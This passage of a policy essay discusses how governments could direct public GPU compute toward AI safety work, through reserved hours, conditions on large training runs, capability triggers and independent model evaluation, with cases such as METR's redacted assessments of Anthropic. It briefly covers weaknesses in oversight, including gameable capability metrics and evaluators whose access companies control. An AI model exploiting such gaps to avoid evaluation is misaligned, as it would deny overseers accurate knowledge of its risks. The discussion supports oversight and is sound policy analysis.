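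Other researchers train safer models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Those models were much harder to retrain for harmful uses. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so training each model on 550 billion tokens would take about 16,000 GPU hours.

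Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at Bristol, could supply nearly 48 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran all the time. Five per cent of that would be enough for more than 50 projects the size of Gemma Scope. But a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, a common threshold for the largest models, would take about 69 million GPU hours, or all of Isambard-AI for nearly a year and a half. A public machine of this size can therefore support a lot of safety research, but not research that requires training a model as large as those of the leading companies.

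### Reserving hours

A government can redirect a computing programme toward safety by moving GPU hours to safety projects, by changing who may apply, or by attaching conditions to use. The simplest method is to reserve a share of the hours for those projects.

In November 2023, before Britain's AI supercomputers were ready, ministers promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute (AISI), priority access to them, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. The Labour government cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer but kept this promise. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed AISI a dedicated track on the AI Research Resource and let the institute allocate those hours itself. By March 2026 AISI was using Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the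 stage with global tech giants* (2026).

The guarantee doesn't include a number, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether AISI keeps its place when others want the machine. The government's venture fund received requests for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is almost 17 months of Isambard-AI's entire capacity. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' allocation, and each company the fund backs can receive up to a million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

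Compute reserved for safety research should be set as a percentage of capacity as well as a minimum number of hours. The planned twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource would raise its speed from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. A fixed allocation equal to 5 per cent of the present capacity would be only 0.25 per cent of the expanded capacity. Unused hours should return to the general pool every month so that the reservation does not leave chips idle.

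Reserving hours leaves fewer for other users. Salmon cites Technopolis's estimate that academics get just under a third of their computing from national facilities, so a large reservation would hurt them more than it would hurt companies that can rent from commercial clouds.

### Priority calls

In a priority call, the operator invites applications in chosen fields, which it can change each time. This suits safety research that no single institute can do. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours on Isambard-AI per project, compared with 10,000 to 150,000 through the ordinary routes described in the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). A single large award could therefore support several safety teams for a year.

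But the call's priority fields are materials science, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) favoured fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. A safety project might fit some of these fields, but neither call lists safety as a priority.

When the US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024, it named safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a theme for early projects. It divided the pilot into open research, work with sensitive data, software and teaching, and did not guarantee safety research a share of the computing hours.

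### Computing from companies

Much of the computing for safety research in Britain now comes from companies. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million of computing over five years for British safety research, to test AI agents and strengthen safeguards (Meese, 2026, *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that British cloud companies will provide the capacity and that researchers will not receive cash. At $2 an hour, $50 million would buy 25 million GPU hours a year, about half of Isambard-AI's capacity. At $4 it would buy half as many, so the amount of computing researchers get depends on the price the partners charge.

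Other pledges are tied to particular projects. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes support from OpenAI and Anthropic for a planned laboratory that will study biological risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. AISI says the fund is worth £27 million and that it chose 60 of the more than 800 teams that applied to the first round. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for some of these teams, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also supports the fund.

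| Funder | Value | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £120 million | Money for AISI's testing, research and technical standards |
| Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing for safety research |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits for the biosecurity laboratory, with access to relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support for the same laboratory |
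| Amazon | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits for the Alignment Project |

The sums are not comparable, because a company can value credits at full price even though they cost much less to supply. Researchers who depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for credits may also hesitate to criticise those companies. A government can avoid this by giving researchers hours on its own machines.

### A right to take hours back

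A government that sells or grants GPU hours to companies could keep the right to recall some of them for urgent safety work. Suppose it sells a company 10 million hours at €2 each and can take back a fifth at 30 days' notice. If the company has to rent 2 million replacement hours at €3, the government would owe it €2 million on top of a refund. At €6 an hour, it would owe €8 million. GPU shortages and emergencies may well coincide, so fixing the compensation in advance or selling the recallable hours at a discount would be safer.

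The British government has a weaker version of this power over the machines it funds. Its roadmap includes a principle of using the AI Research Resource quickly in a crisis, such as a public health threat or security emergency. Something similar worked in March 2020, when the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Its members volunteered time on their supercomputers, and researchers applied for it through a single fast review. Everyone involved agreed that there was a pandemic, but companies and officials may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, so a recall right needs a clear rule about who decides.

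### Conditions on large training runs

A public operator can also refuse to run a very large training job unless the user meets safety conditions. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access to public compute, though their aim is to stop companies capturing most of the value. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes safety conditions that regulators would introduce in stages. Companies would first have to notify the government before a run above a computing threshold, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting, as some dangerous biological experiments do. Companies that refused could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

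Belfield used the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations set in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A condition at the lower threshold would already matter at Isambard-AI, which could complete a run of that size in about eight weeks. A medium European gigafactory, opening with 25,000 chips, could reach 10²⁶ in about four months, and a full-size site with 100,000 could do so in a month.

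A public operator can enforce this kind of condition more easily than a regulator, because it controls the machine and can see how many chips a job uses. But a company could do part of a run elsewhere, so the company would have to declare the total computing used. Developers also improve models after the main training run, sometimes with relatively little computing, so a threshold based only on the number of calculations used in training would miss some dangerous models.

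The condition also works only to the extent that a company needs public compute hours. A start-up that cannot afford commercial prices will probably accept it, but a company that owns hundreds of thousands of chips can go elsewhere. This is why Belfield ties the conditions to the supply of chips in general.

### Triggers

An automatic trigger would shift compute to safety work when AI systems cross a danger threshold. Recent proposals from the leading companies show how difficult it is to choose what to measure.

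On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

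Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that comes at position i, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually goes with greater general ability.

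Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep improving its models without reaching the limit.

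Kaplan's objections also apply to public computers, though neither company was proposing a rule for them. A government would do better to base a trigger on tests of the dangerous abilities themselves, preferably several whose details companies do not know in advance. AISI already tests models and could report the results, though developers cannot be the only ones who decide whether a model has passed.

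Like a stop rule, the trigger needs a stated consequence. For example, if two of three tests show that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, 20 per cent of Isambard-AI's hours might go to safety projects for the next six months. That is about 4.8 million GPU hours, worth nearly $10 million at $2 an hour. A false alarm would cost less than that, because the hours would still produce research. The threshold can therefore be fairly low, as long as the operator has reviewed suitable projects beforehand. Otherwise, the operator may fill the hours with whatever projects are ready.

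On 30 November 2026, AISI published a letter telling Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for cyber defences, testing advanced AI and protecting public services (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His announcement included new money and a new cabinet committee but did not change who uses Britain's public compute.

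### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want governments to create an international AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI", but their proposals differ in purpose.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and model access to study safety on a large scale. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies developing the models, and that these companies might refuse to share them for security reasons.

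Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a Multinational AGI Consortium that would build the most advanced AI while its member states banned everyone else from doing so. Belfield proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would begin with a pilot, increase spending according to the results and then absorb other projects. He hopes it would eventually reach agreements with rival states. He calls the partnership a megaproject and thinks the largest training runs will soon cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions.

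A safety laboratory could fail without leaving the rest of the world worse off, whereas the failure of a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would do wider harm because its members would have relied entirely on one organisation. The consortium would also be very hard to close, since its members would have to either give up advanced AI or let others resume developing it.

CERN's founders protected its purpose in its 1953 convention, under which the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Changing those terms would require the member states' agreement. An AI laboratory could write safety into its founding treaty in the same way, but it could not copy the rule on publication, because some of its results might help people misuse AI. If it kept those results secret, outsiders would lose one of the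 best ways to check whether the laboratory still follows its purpose.

The council of a multinational compute programme would need more than a general commitment to safety. It could reserve a minimum share of computing for safety work, require a two-thirds vote to reduce that share, and give a separate safety board the power to pause a training run. These safeguards would still depend on members' continued agreement, because those that pay most of the bill could threaten to leave, much as Britain wanted to leave the Concorde project.

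### How neuroscientists changed the Human Brain Project

Researchers can also force a large computing project to change direction after it has started. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each expected to cost about €1 billion over ten years. Its leader, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, wanted to simulate the human brain on supercomputers. The EU contributed €54 million to the first phase, which began that October and was due to last 30 months.

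Many neuroscientists thought nobody understood the brain well enough to simulate it. The dispute became public in 2014, when the Human Brain Project's leaders left cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, out of their plan for the next phase. On 7 July more than 150 researchers published an open letter to the European Commission. They asked for an independent review of the project's science and management, and said the money should go to ordinary neuroscience grants if there was no review. They also promised not to apply for the partner projects meant to supply about half the total budget. More than 750 people eventually signed.

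The Human Brain Project asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the German research centre at Jülich, to mediate. Jülich was one of the project's partners, but his committee included critics as well as supporters. Its March 2015 report largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project's leaders had raised unrealistic expectations and that Markram and EPFL held too much power. Markram helped run the project and also sat on the bodies meant to advise and supervise him.

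The Human Brain Project's board abolished the three-man executive committee that included Henry Markram and took over its powers. The project then held an open competition to bring cognitive neuroscience back. In 2016 Katrin Amunts, a brain researcher at Jülich, became its scientific leader. The project's main aim gradually changed from simulating a whole brain to giving researchers shared data, software and computing, which they now use through EBRAINS. The project ended in September 2023 after spending €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million.

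The critics succeeded partly because the Commission funded the project in separate grants of two or three years, and they wrote before it had agreed the next one. They also had influence because the project needed neuroscientists. A computing centre could fill its hours with start-ups instead of safety researchers, so safety researchers would have less influence over it and would need seats on the body that allocates those hours.

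The open letter called on the Commission to reform the project or spend the money elsewhere, and the Commission chose reform. The reformed project was better than the original plan, but nobody can say whether €406 million in ordinary grants would have produced more.

### When redirecting is a mistake

Redirecting compute to safety research can prolong a project that should end. Supporters of a half-empty computing centre could call it a safety centre and ask for more money, much as the Department of Energy kept the FutureGen name for a very different plant. One test is to offer safety researchers a choice between hours at the centre and their market value in cash. If they choose the cash and rent chips elsewhere, they do not need the centre. When the operator decides whether use is high enough to justify new chips, it should not count hours it has pushed onto safety researchers.

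Another objection is that some safety research makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a safety method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method helped make chatbots a commercial success. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rise with general ability, so a better score may only mean that the model is more capable.

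The risk that safety research also speeds up AI progress is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but a weak reason to refuse to fund it. Testing for dangerous abilities probably speeds progress less than new training methods do, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for those methods. A public programme can favour work that would make models safer without making them more commercially valuable, and ask applicants to explain how their results could be misused.

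The hardest objection to answer is that safety researchers often need access to companies' models more than they need chips. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). According to Meese, President Trump barred American companies from testing their models at AISI, then allowed it again in October 2026. During the ban, more hours on Isambard-AI could not have given AISI the newest American models.

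Public chips are still useful for safety research without access to the models that companies run on their own servers. Researchers can download open models, examine their internals and train altered versions, which is hard to do with company-run models. Findings from open models may not hold for the most advanced ones, but the methods often carry over.

Governments could also require companies that use subsidised public compute to let AISI test any model they train with it, including versions without the usual safeguards. The leading companies need the subsidy least, so governments would have to rely on law or on those companies' continued cooperation to test their models.

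## Independent evaluation of programmes and models

Judging whether a public computer was worth buying is a different job from testing the models trained on it, because a computer can be inexpensive and busy and still be used to train an unsafe model. An economist or cost estimator needs the programme's accounts, contracts and application records. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities needs the model, computing time to run it, and answers from the staff who trained it.

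### Before approval

An independent cost estimate should start from the design and the record of similar projects. An estimator who only checks the promoter's spreadsheet will find arithmetic errors but accept most of its assumptions. The estimate must also reach the people who vote on the money. The highest estimate for the Super Collider did not reach them. A government could publish the independent figure beside the promoter's and require the minister to explain in writing why the budget is lower.

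The National Audit Office found that some British business cases for research facilities included little or no money for unexpected costs and did not explain why the budget would be enough. It also noted that sponsors have a reason not to propose projects in stages, since a later stage might be refused. The funder therefore has to insist on stages.

### Reviews at the gates

The US Department of Energy (DOE) divides large projects that it will own into stages, separated by five critical decisions. Britain has used a similar system, called gateway reviews, since 2001.

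| Question | DOE critical decision | British gateway review |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a need? | 0: mission need | 0: strategic assessment; 1: business justification |
| Which option? | 1: preferred option and cost range | 2: delivery strategy |
| Should the money be committed? | 2: baseline; 3: start of construction | 3: investment decision |
| Is it ready to open? | 4: completion | 4: readiness for service |
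| Did it deliver? | None | 5: benefits |

For DOE's largest projects, an office outside the programme that wants the facility prepares its own cost estimate before the department sets the baseline. Scientists and engineers from other laboratories also visit research facilities regularly to question the managers about cost, schedule and design. British reviews are lighter. A small team with no role in the project and no power to stop it spends a few days reading documents and interviewing people, then gives a confidential report to the official in charge.

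The American evidence on overruns is mixed. GAO put DOE's management of contracts and projects on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990. In 2009 it took the Office of Science, which builds research facilities, off the list, but kept the offices responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear clean-up on it. The Office of Science built the Spallation Neutron Source, a $1.4 billion accelerator at Oak Ridge. After a critical review in early 1999, the laboratory brought in a new project director, and it finished the machine in 2006 on time and within budget. The weapons office went through the same five approval decisions for a uranium processing plant, also at Oak Ridge. It set the baseline cost at $6.5 billion in 2018, with about 90 per cent of the design complete, and the estimate later passed $10 billion.

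The reviews alone can't explain such different results. Many engineers have built accelerators and can recognise a weak plan for one, but very few have recently built a uranium plant. A computing centre is closer to the accelerator in this respect. DOE's record also looks better than it should because the department measures overruns from the baseline it sets at decision 2, which excludes any earlier growth in cost.

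Britain's reviews are confidential, which makes their effect hard to judge. In 2011 reviewers examined HS2, a high-speed railway planned from London to the north of England. The Information Commissioner ordered the government to release their report, but the transport secretary vetoed the release in January 2014. The government now publishes a yearly rating for each major project. In July 2023, three years after construction started, it rated HS2 red, meaning that success appeared unachievable. The prime minister cancelled the section to Manchester that October.

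Auditors need the raw accounts between gate reviews, as the Super Collider's tunnelling costs showed. UKRI's infrastructure projects report their own performance and risks every quarter, and they need approval from a manager at the fund to spend more than half of their contingency. A compute programme could require an outside audit when a project asks for that approval.

### What makes an evaluator independent

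The most important questions about an evaluator are who appoints and pays it, whether it sees raw data, whether it can publish, and whether the programme must respond to its findings. The National Audit Office does well on all of them. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons, and the office has a legal right of access to government records and publishes its own reports. The government has to reply when Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examines one of those reports. Garwin's panel on the supersonic airliner had expert members and good access, but the White House could withhold its report.

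The evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource was weaker in how its evaluators were appointed, because the department that ran the programme hired the consultants. Consultants hired this way can do honest work, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposals for evaluating AI companies that would also suit compute programmes, including pooled funding, a rotating list of auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a central problem. A programme could pay 0.5 per cent of its budget into a fund controlled by the national auditor. For a £250 million programme, that would be £1.25 million, nearly five times what Britain spent on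 evaluating the AI Research Resource.

Conflicts of interest can also arise at the funder. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British public research agency, when he accepted a job at Anthropic in 2026. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials initially agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company. Clifford resigned four days after the job became public, and ARIA was not to agree any partnerships with Anthropic until he left in November.

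### What to measure from the first day

The National Audit Office found that UKRI had issued no specific guidance on how to monitor the performance of research facilities. Officials said this made it harder to report publicly on what the facilities achieve. A compute programme can collect most of what it needs automatically, provided it starts when the machine opens:

| Measure | What to record |
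|---|---|
| Use | GPU hours spent on reviewed work, as a share of hours available |
| Cost | Full yearly cost per GPU hour used, beside the market price of a similar cluster |
| Queue | Typical wait for a decision on access, and for a job to start |
| Users | Share of hours by type of organisation, by new users and by the largest user |
| Results | Papers, software, products and safety findings from accepted and refused applicants |

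Evaluators have to consider use and cost together. Suppose a public machine costs £200 million, has 5,000 GPUs that last five years, and needs £20 million a year to run. Over its life it costs £60 million a year and offers 43.8 million GPU hours a year, or £1.37 for each available hour. If people use half of those hours, each hour used costs £2.74. If a similar cluster rents for £2 per GPU hour, the public machine is cheaper only when people use more than about 68 per cent of its available hours.

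Queue lengths mean little if applicants inflate their requests, so the operator should record the hours each project requested, received and used. It should also keep the details of refused applicants, since an evaluator cannot easily reconstruct them years later.

### Comparing accepted and refused applicants

Researchers who are granted computing time will usually publish more than those who are refused it, if only because reviewers chose the stronger applicants. An evaluator can reduce this selection bias by comparing applicants who only just succeeded with those who only just failed, a method known as regression discontinuity. The UK government suggests the method for evaluating AI tools in public services, and it suits computing time just as well.

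Suppose reviewers score applications out of 100 and the available hours run out at a score of 70. Over the next two years, applicants who got access publish an average of 2.0 papers each, and those who were refused publish 0.6. Much of that gap of 1.4 probably comes from differences between the applicants that existed before anyone used the computer. The evaluator therefore compares only the 60 applicants who scored 70 to 72 with the 60 who scored 67 to 69, because reviewers could barely tell these groups apart. If the accepted group averages 1.5 papers and the refused group 1.1, access added about 0.4 papers per applicant.

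A three-point gap in scores may still reflect a small difference in quality, so evaluators normally fit a line to each side of the cut-off:

Y = a + τD + b(s − 70) + cD(s − 70)

Y is the number of papers, s is the score, and D is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The lines account for any rise in papers with the score, and τ is the remaining jump in papers at a score of 70.

One round of applications may be too small to detect an effect. If the number of papers per person has a standard deviation of 1.5, a simple comparison of two groups of 60 people has a margin of error of about 0.54 papers, so the true effect could be zero even if the measured effect were 0.4. Pooling four similar rounds would cut the margin to 0.27, which would be enough to conclude that an effect of 0.4 was probably real.

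Reviewers who know the cut-off may nudge favoured applicants over it, so they should fix their scores before they learn it, and the evaluator should check for an unusual cluster of scores at 70 and 71. Refused applicants may ignore a survey, so the application form should ask everyone to agree to a follow-up. Some refused applicants will rent chips elsewhere, so the comparison measures what public hours add to the computing people can already get, which is what the funder needs to know.

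The answer applies only to borderline projects, and the strongest projects may gain much more. It is still a good guide to whether the programme should expand, because expansion would admit the applicants just below the cutoff.

A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, has awarded small grants partly by lottery since 2022. A compute programme could hold a lottery among applications scoring 60 to 80, or choose at random which applicants get access six months earlier.

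### Outside testing of models in late 2026

AI companies still largely decide who tests their most advanced models, and on what terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside assessors under specified conditions. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

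The best-documented case is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, at Anthropic. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it model access and computing credits, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. Its terms changed during 2026:

- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit the summary.
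- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.
- For its November assessment METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

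In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of METR's team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

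METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. METR reported few important redactions in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to the companies, and relies on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The last weakness is the most serious. Still, METR publicly corrected Anthropic's account, so even this limited independence told the public something new. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the methods are too unsettled for anyone to "verify" or "audit" safety,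 so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. On her view, redaction does more harm here than in financial auditing, where accountants agree on the rules.

### Conditions a public funder could set

A public funder has more power than METR because it controls the hours and can write terms into the access agreement. It should impose the full terms only on large training runs, perhaps from 10²⁵ calculations, the level the EU's AI Act uses. A hospital team adapting a small model does not need them. For a large run, the agreement could say that:

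- the funder picks the evaluator, and its lead assessors hold no shares in the company
- the evaluator may see a list of model versions, records and staff agreed before training starts
- the evaluator publishes its findings, and someone outside the company settles disputes over redactions
- the company replies in writing before it releases the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the rule on shares, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing access beforehand, so that a company cannot restrict it after a review finds something unfavourable.

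The public machine can also host the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who controls each evaluation team's computing power and whether a provider can cut it off. If the trained model stays on the public machine until testing ends, the company can't cut off the evaluator halfway. The tests need little computing power compared with training. A training run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million GPU hours, and 1 per cent of that is enough for about 25 tests of 10 billion tokens each.

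### Delay, secrecy and security

Ten working days of testing would add about a quarter to the eight weeks that a run of 10²⁵ calculations would take on Isambard-AI. Other users can run work on the chips during testing, so the delay affects the company much more than the programme. Evaluators can shorten the delay by testing unfinished versions during training, though they still have to test the final model. The agreement should set a time limit that starts when the evaluator has full access, so neither side gains by being slow. An 11-week study would delay every release too long and would work better as a yearly review of the company.

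Secrecy is harder to deal with. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British office, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted version. She wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The point about other developers is also a safety argument, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could help less careful companies. But it only justifies keeping the details from the public, and Byrne (2026) wrote back on 4 December to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

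A funder can settle in advance how confidential evidence will be handled by requiring two versions of each evaluation. The full version would go to the funder and the relevant parliamentary committee, and the public version would mark every conclusion that rests on withheld evidence. Some companies will refuse these terms and rent chips elsewhere, but a company that takes public money has a weaker case for withholding information about its risks from the legislators who approved the funding.

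Evaluators are also a security risk, because each one gives attackers another way in. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to reach public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case. If evaluators tested on the public machine, they would not need their own copy of the model, and the operator could log everything they did. Testing there would also make the machine a more attractive target, so the programme would have to budget for stronger security than an ordinary university computer needs.
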